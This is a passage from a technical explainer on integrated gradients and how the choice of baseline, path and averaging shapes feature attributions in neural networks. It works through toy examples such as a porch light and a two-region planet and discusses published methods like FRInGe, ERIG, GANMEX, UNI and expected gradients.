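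As Sundararajan and colleagues note, averages over several paths also satisfy the four axioms. Baseline Shapley is such an average. Some combinations with negative weights satisfy them too. With two features, for example, one can double the scores from the order "x1 first" and subtract the scores from the order "x2 first". The resulting method is linear and complete, and it gives zero to any feature that the model ignores. On g it gives (2, −1), so x2 gets a negative score although raising x2 never lowers the output. Only a further axiom can exclude this, for example that if the function never falls when a feature rises, no feature that has risen from its baseline value gets a negative score. This axiom is natural in cost sharing, where a negative share would mean paying somebody to take part, but less obvious for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as a feature rises.

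The symmetry condition doesn't apply to the hot dogs, because the stall has 1 bun and 3 sausages. A method could satisfy the condition by using the straight line whenever two features have the same start and end values, and some other path when they don't. Requiring that scores not depend on the units of the features rules this out. Changing the units can convert any baseline and input to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the method has to use the same path shape for all inputs.

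With this requirement, Sundararajan and colleagues' argument holds for paths that never turn back. If the path strays from the diagonal, one can construct a function that is symmetric in the two features but changes only in the region where the path does so. The path then assigns more attribution to one feature than to the other, which breaks symmetry.

IG is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry, but baseline Shapley, which uses more than one path, also preserves it. Part of the case for the straight line is that it is simple and takes little computation. These are good practical reasons to use it, but they don't show that its division of the credit is the correct one.

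### What IG inherits from both sides

IG is computed from gradients, so their noise affects its scores. Averaging along the line removes fluctuations in a feature's slope that cancel out, but not the rest. For example, the earlier ripple barely changed g's output but shifted its IG scores by 1 and −1. A completeness check can't detect these errors because they cancel in the sum.

IG's path also passes through the saturated regions that make a single gradient misleading. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) note that the output may change rapidly early on the path and then level off, so that most of the information comes from a short segment and the later steps add mostly noise. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) averaged the output over 100 photographs along a 200-step path and found that it was flat at first, then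 changed rapidly, then plateaued for a long stretch.

Using too few steps can produce the wrong score. In an extreme case, the function is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the baseline is 0 and the input is 100. The output rises only in the first hundredth of the path. With 20 steps, the first gradient is measured at x = 5, where the function is already flat, so the computed score is 0 instead of 1. The completeness check exposes the error in this case.

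Like global perturbations, IG gives the model unfamiliar inputs. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between a word's vector and the zero vector doesn't represent any word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector isn't a valid input for a text network, though they report that it works well as a baseline.

IG also inherits the problem of giving no credit to features whose values match the baseline. With a black baseline, the body of the black camera gets no credit from IG either, however steep the gradients along the path. According to *GANMEX*, fixed baselines can also cause the opposite error and overemphasise regions that differ from the baseline.

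### Changing the path

Some methods try to reduce noise and saturation by changing the path from the baseline to the input. Guided IG, from 2021, first moves the features whose slopes are currently small, to avoid steep and erratic regions. BlurIG blurs the image instead of fading it, so its path runs from a heavily blurred version to the sharp one.

These changes don't all preserve the same properties. BlurIG's path depends only on the image, whereas Guided IG's also depends on the model. Guided IG still satisfies completeness but generally not linearity, because the path for the sum of two models may differ from the paths for the individual models.

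*FRInGe* plans the route in terms of the model's predictions. Its goal is a uniform prediction, with a probability of 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes, rather than an image. The method takes the square roots of the class probabilities, which turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and plots the shortest arc to the goal. With two classes, for instance, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28). The method then changes the image in small steps so that the model's predictions follow the arc as closely as possible, with penalties that keep the changes smooth. It adds up the gradients of the class score along this route.

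Martino and Tschiatschek compared the method with ten others on six image classifiers. In the insertion test, one starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the model's confidence. Deletion blurs the pixels in the same order, so lower values are better. MAS insertion also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in confidence. For Inception-v3 they report:

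| Method | Insertion | Deletion | MAS insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.647 | 0.271 | 0.673 |
| Guided IG | 0.675 | 0.242 | 0.701 |
| BlurIG | 0.758 | 0.174 | 0.735 |
| FRInGe | 0.709 | 0.240 | 0.761 |

FRInGe had the highest MAS insertion on five of the six classifiers. BlurIG led on plain insertion and deletion, perhaps because its path resembles the blurring in the tests, as Martino and Tschiatschek say. They tuned their settings on some of the evaluation images, so the comparison may somewhat favor FRInGe.

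Martino and Tschiatschek's own ablations cast doubt on how much the geometry helps. Without the smoothness penalties, FRInGe's MAS insertion for Inception-v3 falls to 0.681, barely above IG. A simpler version that also drops the model-based geometry for choosing each step scored slightly higher on all six classifiers than the version that drops only the penalties. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the smoothing. The geometry may still help when combined with smoothing, but they show smoothing without the geometry for only one image.

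The method is also slow, taking 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as IG with 300 steps and about 160 seconds per image for Inception-v3.

The method still uses a baseline image. Its scores explain the difference in output between the input and the image where the search ends, whether or not the model is undecided about that image. A user of IG knows that the baseline is black, but a user of this method has to inspect the last image to learn what the scores are relative to. On ResNet-50, the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual difference in output was 42% of that difference, compared with about 1% on ResNet-18.

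### Changing the weights

Myana and colleagues leave the path alone and change how each step's credit is divided. At step k, let δ_k be the change in output and s_i the slope for feature i. Their method, ERIG, gives feature i the amount

δ_k · exp(s_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j²/τ).

The fractions add up to 1 at every step, so the scores add up to the total change in output. The temperature τ controls how strongly the steepest features dominate. If τ is large, all features get nearly equal fractions, and a jump in one slope hardly changes them. Myana and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to 1/τ, on how much a small change in the image can alter the scores through its effect on the fractions. They find that τ = 3 works well for several networks.

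They compared ERIG with IG, SmoothGrad and IDGI, an earlier method whose shares are proportional to s_i², among others. These are some of the results for ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Overlap with the object | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 1.1 |

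Overlap measures how well the map matches a hand-drawn outline of the object. Instability is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, taken for the worst of 50 small random changes to the image. Across six ImageNet networks, ERIG beat the next-best method by an average of 0.44% on the pixel-ranking tests and 28% on overlap, and it was about 55 times as stable on the three stability measures.

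The tie on ranking is unsurprising, because ERIG and IDGI both order the features by squared slope at every step. The gain in stability is harder to interpret, because a map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable, and raising τ brings ERIG closer to such a map. Myana and colleagues warn that stability doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. They also report that ranking and overlap are best at intermediate temperatures, so at τ = 3 the map still separates some features from others.

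ERIG's shares are never zero, so it conflicts with Sensitivity(b). For example, the model f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores x2. With a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1) and τ = 3, the slopes are 1 and 0, so x1 gets exp(1/3)/(exp(1/3) + 1), about 58% of the credit, and x2 gets the other 42%. IG attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

Squaring the slopes also loses their signs. For x1 − x2 at (2, 1), IG gives (2, −1), but ERIG gives (0.5, 0.5), crediting x2 with half of the increase even though x2 reduced it. Myana and colleagues test a variant that restores the signs, but in this example it gives (0.5, −0.5), which no longer adds up to the change of 1.

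In return, ERIG can give credit to a feature that equals its baseline value, such as a black pixel with a black baseline, because the displacement doesn't appear in its formula. For the same reason, it can also attribute a change in the output to a feature that hasn't changed.

### Using only part of the path

One can also skip the part of the path far from the input, where the intermediate images may be least like the training data. For g, starting halfway along the line in effect makes (0.5, 0.5) the baseline. Each feature then gets a score of 0.125, and the scores add up to 0.25, the rise in output from there to the input.

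Dividing each score by the feature's change over that range gives 0.5 for the whole line, 0.25 for the second half and 0.05 for the last tenth. As the range shrinks, these values approach the gradient at (1, 1), which is zero. A shorter range avoids strange inputs, but its scores increasingly miss the effects of saturated features, which is the problem IG was meant to fix. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, any range that starts above 1 gives a score of zero.

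## Choosing a single baseline

Starting integrated gradients (IG) halfway along the path changed the scores for g because it changed the baseline. A method that uses a baseline explains why the model returned this output rather than its output at the baseline. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing which question to answer, and one prediction can have several correct explanations.

### One output, several contrasts

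Consider a porch light that comes on when something moves near the door, unless it is light outside:

h(x1, x2) = x1·(1 − x2).

Here x1 is 1 for movement and 0 for stillness, and x2 is 1 for full daylight and 0 for darkness. Somebody walks up to the door at night, so the input is (1, 0) and the output is 1.

A neighbour may ask why the light is on when it was off a minute ago. The baseline is then a still night, (0, 0), and only x1 differs, so IG attributes the whole change to movement. Someone who passed the empty porch at noon may ask why the light is on now when it was off then, which makes the baseline (0, 1). A fraction α of the way along the straight line from this baseline to the input, the point is (α, 1 − α), and the slopes are α for x1 and −α for x2. The slopes average 1/2 and −1/2, and the displacements are 1 and −1, so each feature scores 1/2. A postman who came at noon and saw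 no light may ask a third question, for which the baseline is (1, 1).

| Baseline | Output there | Score of x1 (movement) | Score of x2 (light level) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), still night | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), still noon | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1), movement at noon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is near zero. All three baselines pass this check, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The baselines in between also pass. The scores are 1 − b/2 and b/2 from (0, b), and (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2 from (a, 1). A developer can therefore get any split of the credit by choosing among baselines with an output of exactly zero.

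Even a linear model has this problem. The house model predicts zero heat demand both on a still day at 20 degrees and at about 21.7 degrees with a wind of 5 metres per second. With the second baseline, the cold accounts for all 5 kilowatts of the heat demand and the wind for none.

### Four criteria

Checking for a neutral output is still useful because, if the output at the baseline is zero, the attribution scores add up to the output itself, with no baseline output to subtract. But in a classifier with many classes, a near-zero output for one class is weak evidence that the baseline is an empty image, since a photograph of a dog also has a cat probability near zero.

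Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For that model, a baseline of zero would signal danger instead of representing a missing measurement.

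A baseline should also resemble the data, because training doesn't constrain how a model responds to very unusual inputs. It should suit the question too. Using a healthy blood sugar level as the baseline helps explain why a patient is at more risk than a healthy person. A doctor deciding whether the patient has one disease or another may prefer to use a typical case of the other disease as the baseline.

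These criteria conflict. A healthy patient is a realistic and relevant baseline, but the patient's measurements carry a lot of information, and the predicted risk is low but not zero. A plain black image carries little information but differs from almost everything in the training data. A photograph of another object resembles the training data, but its content can show up in the attributions. Relevance to the question should come first, because the question determines which kind of information the baseline should lack.

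### Plain, blurred and random images

People who use image classifiers often want to know why the network classified an image as "cat" but have no particular contrast in mind. They need a baseline image that represents the absence of content.

The usual baseline is a plain colour, even though features equal to the baseline get no credit, as described earlier. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) applied IG with a black baseline to photographs with altered brightness or saturation. IG failed to pick out dark parts of the objects, such as the hull of a boat or the top of a boot.

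A baseline set to the mean of the training data treats a feature as absent when it has its average value. For images, using the mean of each colour channel gives a uniform picture, which hides objects of that colour. For other data, the mean may be a value that never occurs. If 65% of loan applicants own their home, the mean of that feature is 0.65, but every applicant has a value of either 0 or 1. A mean baseline suits questions about what is unusual in an input, such as why the house needs more heat today than on an average day.

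A blurred copy of the image treats fine detail as absent and keeps the broad areas of light and colour. This matches the everyday idea of not being able to make something out, but it favours edges. Suppose that a row of pixels has the values

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

and that blurring replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, with the end values repeated beyond the row. The baseline is then

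0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1,

so the displacement is zero everywhere except at the two pixels beside the edge. Only these two can get any credit, even if the network responds to the white area as a whole. A stronger blur widens the band without removing the preference. Choi and colleagues add that a network trained on blurred images, as many are to make them robust, may be just as confident about the blurred copy as about the original. In that case there is almost no difference in output to explain. They also found that maps from a blurred baseline were poor when the input itself was blurred.

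The baseline can instead give every pixel a random value from the allowed range. This avoids favouring one colour, but some values will be close to the actual ones by chance. In a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, around 5,000 pixels will be within 0.05 of their baseline value, and the map will have gaps there that don't reflect the pixels' importance. Another random baseline would put the gaps elsewhere, so averaging over many random baselines, which the next section covers, fills them in.

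Sturmfels and colleagues also try Gaussian noise centred on the image. With little noise, the object stays clearly visible, so the baseline represents a slightly disturbed image rather than a missing one. With more noise, the baseline approaches the uniformly random image.

The most-distant baseline moves every pixel to whichever end of the allowed range is further away. No pixel can then equal its baseline value, so no colour automatically gets a score of zero. However, Sturmfels and colleagues object that the baseline image contains a lot of information about the original. For a black-and-white drawing, it is the photographic negative, which is as easy to read as the drawing. The baseline also jumps in the middle of the range, from 1 for a grey of 0.49 to 0 for a grey of 0.51. If both pixels have the same positive average slope, the first gets a negative score and the second a positive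 one, though no viewer could tell them apart.

### Text and climate data

For text, one usually replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros or with the embedding of a placeholder such as MASK. Zeros treat a word as absent when its embedding lies at the origin, which may have an unintended meaning for the network, whereas MASK treats the word as present but unknown. Both keep the number of words the same, so neither can be used to measure the contribution of sentence length. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as another possible reference. That would suit a question about word choice, because the meaning stays roughly the same.

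For climate researchers, the average state of some period is often a natural baseline, but they still have to choose the period. In *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) trained a network to estimate global warming from a map of one year's temperatures. They found that the attributions depended strongly on the baseline and concluded that different baselines answer different scientific questions.

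A made-up planet with two regions of equal size shows how large the effect can be. The model returns the average temperature of the two:

| | Arctic | Tropics | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-industrial mean | −20 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the last decade | −16 | 26 | 5 |
| This year | −17 | 27 | 5 |

Compared with pre-industrial times, the Arctic contributed 1.5 degrees of warming and the tropics 1 degree. Compared with the last decade, the Arctic contributed −0.5 degrees and the tropics 0.5 degrees. The Arctic's score changes sign even though the model is linear and the input is the same. A headline about "the region responsible for this year's temperature" would be meaningless unless it gave the period of comparison.

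### An example of another class

A baseline from another class makes the contrast between the two classes explicit. *GANMEX* uses such a baseline to explain why a classifier chose one class rather than another specified class. For example, apples and oranges are both round, so shape may explain why a picture was classified as an apple rather than a banana, but it shouldn't explain why the picture was classified as an apple rather than an orange.

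According to *GANMEX*, attributing the apple score minus the orange score with a black baseline often fails to give this contrast, because the images between black and the apple picture never look like an orange. The orange score and its slopes stay near zero throughout, so subtracting them changes little, and the attributions are practically those for the question "why an apple?".

The method looks for the image z that makes

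distance from x to z − log R(z) − log S(z)

as small as possible, where R(z) is the probability that z is a realistic image and S(z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the other class. The image should therefore be close to the input, look real and belong to the right class. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, makes the baseline. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, it can keep most of the loop, erase the top right and close a smaller circle below.

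All three terms are necessary. Without R, the search may find a tiny, unnatural change that fools the classifier. Restricting the search to training images guarantees realism, but even the nearest one is often very different from the input, so the map also shows differences that don't matter to the class. S has to come from the classifier being explained. When the researchers used a separate model to judge the class while training the image generator, and then replaced the original classifier's weights with random numbers, the maps hardly changed, so they evidently depended more on the generator than on the classifier.

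The researchers tested the baselines on images made by pasting an object onto a background scene. If two classes share the scene and differ in the object, the credit should go to the object, and vice versa. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the shared part by the average in the part that differs, so lower values are better. With IG they got:

| What differs between the classes | Zero baseline | Nearest training image | GANMEX baseline |
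| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.027 |

The improvement is clear, particularly for scenes. But the last value is still above 1, so a pixel in the shared object got slightly more attribution than one in the scene, even though only the scene distinguished the classes.

The contrast with another class is most useful for mistakes, because the natural question is then why the classifier didn't choose the correct label. In one example, a network mistook a ship for an aeroplane, and the map highlighted the ship's pointed front and the absence of a sea horizon. For an ordinary prediction with a thousand classes, somebody has to choose the class to compare against. The paper leaves open how to use the method for the general question "why this class?" Training the generator also gets harder with larger images, more classes and fewer examples of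 each class.

Even the nearest realistic example may not be unique. If the porch light's features can only be 0 or 1, a still night and movement at noon are equally close to the input, and the light is off in both. Using the still night as the baseline gives all the credit to the movement, while using movement at noon gives it all to the darkness.

In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) take the baseline from another class to explain pathology classifiers. These classifiers cut a very large microscope image of tissue, called a slide, into patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and combine the lists to decide whether the slide contains a tumour. To explain the result for a tumour slide, they draw the baseline patches from 30 slides without tumours. They chose this baseline because a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the classifier, the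 mean over the dataset is weighted towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide being explained.

They also change what IG explains, from one class score to the squared distance between the list of class scores at the current point and the list at the baseline. On a dataset of lymph node slides, they started with healthy patches, replaced them with patches from the tumour slide in order of attribution, and recorded how soon the classifier gave the right answer. With one of the two classifiers, their method scored 0.950 and plain IG 0.891.

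This result doesn't support the choice of baseline, because both methods used the same one. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, scored 0.893, so the healthy patches gave ordinary IG no advantage in this test. The medical argument for the baseline is still sensible, since pathologists want to know what distinguishes a slide from healthy tissue. The argument is less straightforward for the three kidney cancers in another of the paper's datasets, where each cancer can be compared with two other classes.

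### A baseline learned from the model

Choi and colleagues want to avoid outside assumptions about what absence looks like, so they derive the baseline from the model itself. Their method, UNI, first makes the model partly forget the input and then searches for an image to which the original model responds in the way that the forgetful model responds to the input:

1. Let θ be the network's weights and L its training loss on the input. Take one step of length η in the direction that increases the loss fastest, θ′ = θ + η·∇L/‖∇L‖.
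2. Run the network with the weights θ′ on the input and note its class probabilities.
3. Return to the original weights and change the input in ten small steps, so that the probabilities move towards those from step 2. Keep the changed image within a distance ε of the input.
4. Use the final image as the baseline for IG.

"Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations" proposes that a baseline should be specific to the image, contain less information about the class than the image does, and reflect only the model's own biases. The model's confidence should also rise steadily along the path from the baseline to the input. On ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position on the path and confidence averaged 0.97 for the paper's method, UNI, and 0.69 for integrated gradients from a black image.

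UNI also did well in the insertion and deletion tests from the previous section. On ResNet-18 its insertion score was 0.64, compared with 0.26 for IG, and its deletion score was 0.06, compared with 0.10. On a vision transformer, another path method had a slightly lower and therefore better deletion score. UNI's maps were also harder to manipulate. For VGG-16, 35.7% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels kept their place in the top 1,000 after an attack, compared with 25.5% for IG. (The published figures for ResNet-18 and Swin-T, two of the other networks, are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

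Part of UNI's advantage may come from numerical error. The default in these experiments was 15 steps along the path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. If the IG maps also used 15 steps, the error would be far larger on the long path from a black image than on UNI's short one.

The short path also changes what the scores explain. Choi and colleagues set ε to 0.25, measured as Euclidean distance. Taken literally, this means that no single feature can differ from the input by more than 0.25, and a change spread evenly over 150,000 features would be about 0.0006 per feature. They report that the procedure can erase or hide the important parts of an image, but a limit this small leaves little room for changes that a person would notice. For the porch light, moving 0.25 straight downhill from (1, 0) leads to about (0.82, 0.18), where the output is still 0.68. Each feature gets a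 score of 0.16. These scores correctly explain the drop of 0.32, but they don't explain why the light is on rather than off.

UNI is therefore more local than IG with a black-image baseline, which may be an advantage for studying how the model behaves near an input. But the claim that it makes no outside assumptions is too strong, because someone has to choose η, ε and the distance measure. A larger ε would allow the search to reach a different baseline.

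### Can a score pick the baseline?

The arguments leave several candidates, and experiments might help to choose among them. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the baseline for three path methods, using ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet images. The baselines were a zero image, an image with the mean colour, and a blurred copy of the input. One of the path methods, which they introduce in the paper, breaks the difference between baseline and input into simple patterns and adds the strongest ones first, so that broad shapes appear on the path before fine texture.

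| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The numbers are DiffID scores, which are the model's average confidence during the insertion test minus its average confidence during the deletion test. Higher is better. For IG from a zero baseline, Kim and colleagues report 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion in their main experiment, so DiffID is 0.159. The subtraction is meant to cancel the effect of showing the network strange, half-finished images, to the extent that this effect is the same in both averages.

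Replacing a zero baseline with a blurred image nearly doubles IG's score, and IG with a blurred baseline scores higher than Guided IG with a zero baseline. A comparison of two methods that uses only a zero baseline may therefore measure how well each method works with that baseline.

The best baseline in the table depends on the method. A blurred image is best for IG, the mean for Guided IG, and zero for Spectral IG. Kim and colleagues take the small range of their own method's scores as a sign that it is robust to the choice of baseline. The score is robust, but the attributions may not be, because DiffID depends only on the order of the pixels, and two quite different orders can get the same score.

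There is a deeper problem, which is that the test needs a baseline too. Something has to fill the place of the pixels that are missing. The porch light shows what follows. From a still night, IG ranks the movement first. From movement at noon, it ranks the darkness first. Now test both rankings, and average the output before any change, after one and after both:

| Ranking | Removed features take values from (0, 0) | Removed features take values from (1, 1) |
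| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement first | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Darkness first | −1/3 | 1/3 |

Each ranking scores best when the test uses the baseline that produced it. With the baseline (0, 0), for example, inserting the movement turns the light on immediately, while inserting the darkness changes nothing because the baseline is already dark.

Sturmfels and colleagues saw a hint of this with real images. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing them with either mean or blurred values. The blurred baseline did especially well when the replacement values were also blurred. They wondered whether a baseline of random noise would similarly benefit from replacing pixels with noise, but did not test this. They declined to name a best baseline.

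A high DiffID score is useful to someone who wants to find the pixels that matter under one particular kind of removal, but it doesn't help them decide which kind of removal to care about.

### Deciding by the input alone

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the requirement that the model's output at the baseline be near zero. They compare a baseline to the reference point for a car's speed, which people usually leave unstated because everybody assumes it is the road. In their view, one should choose the baseline by looking only at the input, accept whatever output the model gives there, and explain the difference from that output.

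Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in images and returns a class score and box coordinates for each one. DETR still returns boxes and scores when given a black image. Nothing forces the coordinates towards zero, and a zero coordinate only marks the edge of the image, which is no more neutral than any other position. They suggest that the near-zero rule seemed to work because people mostly applied IG to classifiers, whose softmax pushes the probability of most classes close to zero.

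Suppose a model places the left edge of a box at 120 pixels for a photograph and at 80 for the black image. The attributions should then add up to 40. Anyone who reads them as explaining the full 120 will misjudge every feature's share. Cui and Fan are right that the baseline output belongs in the explanation whenever it isn't zero, and their argument applies to most models that predict a quantity.

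They allow any input as the baseline, depending on what the user wants to compare, but recommend an all-zero image for explaining a single picture. They argue that people and models both understand images through pixel values, whose implicit reference is zero. This argument is weaker because zero is a product of the encoding, as the shifted MNIST images showed, and a person describing a black cat on a white sofa doesn't describe the sofa as a departure from black.

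Cui and Fan also propose judging attributions by the gap between their sum and the actual difference in output. This is the completeness check from the earlier sections. It can't help choose a baseline, because IG with enough steps satisfies it for every baseline. For the porch light, the gap is zero in all three rows of the first table.

### Hidden activations

Researchers also attribute outputs to activations, the numbers that units inside a network pass to the next layer. In *Interpretability*, a post about using IG between hidden layers, Apollo Research admits that it has no principled way to pick the baseline there.

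The meaning of a zero activation also depends on the encoding, even though zero looks like a natural baseline because a unit at zero sends nothing on. The next layer's constants can cancel a shift in the activations, just as they did for the shifted MNIST images. A zero baseline can also be inconsistent between layers, because the sigmoid function returns 0.5 for an input of 0.

The mean activation has a similar problem. Suppose the input of a ReLU is −1 for half the data and 1 for the other half. The mean input is 0, for which the ReLU returns 0, but the mean output is 0.5. Attributions from the first layer then account for the output's difference from 0, while attributions in the next layer are relative to an output of 0.5, so completeness fails when credit passes from layer to layer.

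Cui and Fan avoid this inconsistency by choosing a baseline for the network's input, running the network on it, and using the resulting activations as the baseline in each hidden layer. Every layer's attributions then add up to the same difference in output. Cui and Fan criticise an earlier method for object detectors because it implicitly uses an all-zero layer as its baseline, and no image is known to produce those activations.

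Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, learn the replacement value instead. They switch off one component of a network by fixing its activation at the constant that minimises the network's average loss over the data. The remaining increase in loss measures the component's importance. It can't exceed the increase from using zero or the mean, because the search could have chosen either. They report that the method helps with several tasks, including finding the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

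A small example shows why this can be fairer. An activation a is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, and the rest of the network computes |a − 2|, which is 1 for both values. Replacing a with zero changes the result to 2, and replacing it with its mean, 2, changes the result to 0, so both baselines make the activation look important. A constant of 1 or 3 leaves the result at 1 and gives the activation an importance of zero.

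The learned constant is suitable for measuring how much the network relies on a component on average over a task. It is less suitable for explaining a single output, because it depends on the whole dataset and the loss, and doesn't correspond to any situation that a user could compare the input with.

### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks authors to state the choices that define the method:

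- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, which may be a single baseline or a distribution
- the path from the reference to the input
- the distribution of perturbations
- the rule for passing credit back through the network, if the method uses one

Their reason is that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. When the choices are recorded, a reader can at least tell whether two maps were made to answer different questions or conflict on the same one.

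For the porch light, it would be enough to report that IG along a straight line from a baseline of a still noon, where the output is 0, gives movement and darkness 1/2 each. If another author uses a still night as the baseline and reports 1 for movement and 0 for darkness, the two results don't contradict each other.

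## Removing a feature by averaging over other values

The three baselines for the porch light gave three different splits of the credit. Instead of choosing one, a developer can average over many baselines and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose that of 100 past moments, 45 were still nights and 45 were still noons, while something moved at noon in 5 and at night in the other 5. For the same input as before, movement at night, the average scores are

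movement: 0.45 · 1 + 0.45 · 1/2 + 0.05 · 0 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.675

light level: 0.45 · 0 + 0.45 · 1/2 + 0.05 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.275.

The last term in each line is zero because that baseline equals the input. The scores add up to 0.95, which is the output (1) minus the average output (0.05).

These scores explain why the light is on now when it is usually off, rather than why it was off at some other particular moment. Removing a feature here means treating its value as unknown and averaging over the values it might have had, so nobody has to find a single value to represent its absence.

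### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, turn this idea into a method. They average integrated gradients (IG) over baselines x′ drawn from the training data. Since IG is itself an average over points on a line, the two averages merge into one:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · (slope for feature i at x′ + α·(x − x′))],

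where E stands for the average over random training examples x′ and random numbers α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, draw one x′ and one α, compute the expression with a single gradient, repeat, and average the results.

The merger saves a lot of computing. Running IG with 200 steps from each of 100 baselines takes 20,000 gradients, whereas *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 draws for its maps. But random draws introduce error. For the smoke-detector function g at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the only baseline, a single draw gives each detector a score of 1 − α, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 2. The average of 100 draws typically misses the correct total of 1 by about 6%, while 100 evenly spaced steps miss it by 1%. Using baselines that vary adds further error.

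Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training, so they needed a method that took little compute. They add a term to the training loss that penalises unwanted attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One draw per training example was enough, because the errors average out over many examples.

Erion and colleagues also compared expected gradients with IG on 18 tests, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, and they report a p-value of 0.00007. That p-value assumes the tests are independent, but they are variants of one another, and the differences were only about 0.1% to 7%. The results therefore favour expected gradients less decisively than the p-value suggests.

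### What averaging cures and what it hides

Averaging over baselines largely fixes the problem that a single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of its own colour. When the baselines are photographs, most are lighter than the black camera at any given position, so the camera's pixels differ from them and can receive attribution. Averaging also fills the gaps that a single random baseline leaves where it happens to be close to the input.

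However, someone still has to choose the distribution of baselines. For a linear model, averaging the scores over many baselines gives the same result as using the mean of those baselines, so the Arctic's contribution to this year's temperature still depends on which years go into the average. The paths from the baselines to the input also still pass through unfamiliar inputs.

Averaging introduces a new problem because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. In the house model, suppose the day is at 10 °C, half the baselines are at 0 °C and half are at 20 °C, all with the same wind as that day. The temperature lowers the heat demand by 3 kilowatts compared with the cold baselines and raises it by 3 kilowatts compared with the warm ones. Its average score is therefore zero, even though temperature is the only feature that differs between the day and the baselines.

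Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend such zeros. They argue that a feature at its average value doesn't contribute to the output's deviation from the average. They discuss the function x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2), where each feature is independently 1 or 2 in the data. If x1 is 2 in 90% of the data and x2 is 2 in only 10%, x1 scores 0.1 and x2 scores 0.9. According to Janzing and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard the unequal scores as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think it reasonable for the more unusual value to get more credit.

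Janzing and colleagues are right when the question is what makes this input unusual. But the house model does use temperature, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the zero that it doesn't. Reporting the average size of the contributions, ignoring sign (3 kilowatts), alongside their average (0) would prevent this mistake.

Cancellation can reduce every feature's score to zero. This happens for a linear model when the baselines are the input plus Gaussian noise ε, because the displacement is −ε, which averages to zero. The baselines average to the input, so there is no difference in output left to explain. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" notes that this version of expected gradients is similar to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. It lists two differences, one of which is that SmoothGrad multiplies each slope by the noisy input, while expected gradients multiplies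 it by the noise alone. On a linear model, SmoothGrad therefore averages to slope times input and expected gradients averages to zero.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

Unlike using a single baseline, averaging requires us to decide which examples the replacement values should come from. Suppose a bank's model uses a loan applicant's age and years of employment, and the applicant is 19. If we remove the years of employment, we could draw replacement values from all applicants, including those who have worked for 30 years, or only from applicants who are about 19.

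Let S be the set of features we keep, x_S their actual values, and X_R random values for the removed features. Marginal replacement draws X_R from the data without regard to the features that remain:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Conditional replacement draws it only from cases that match them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

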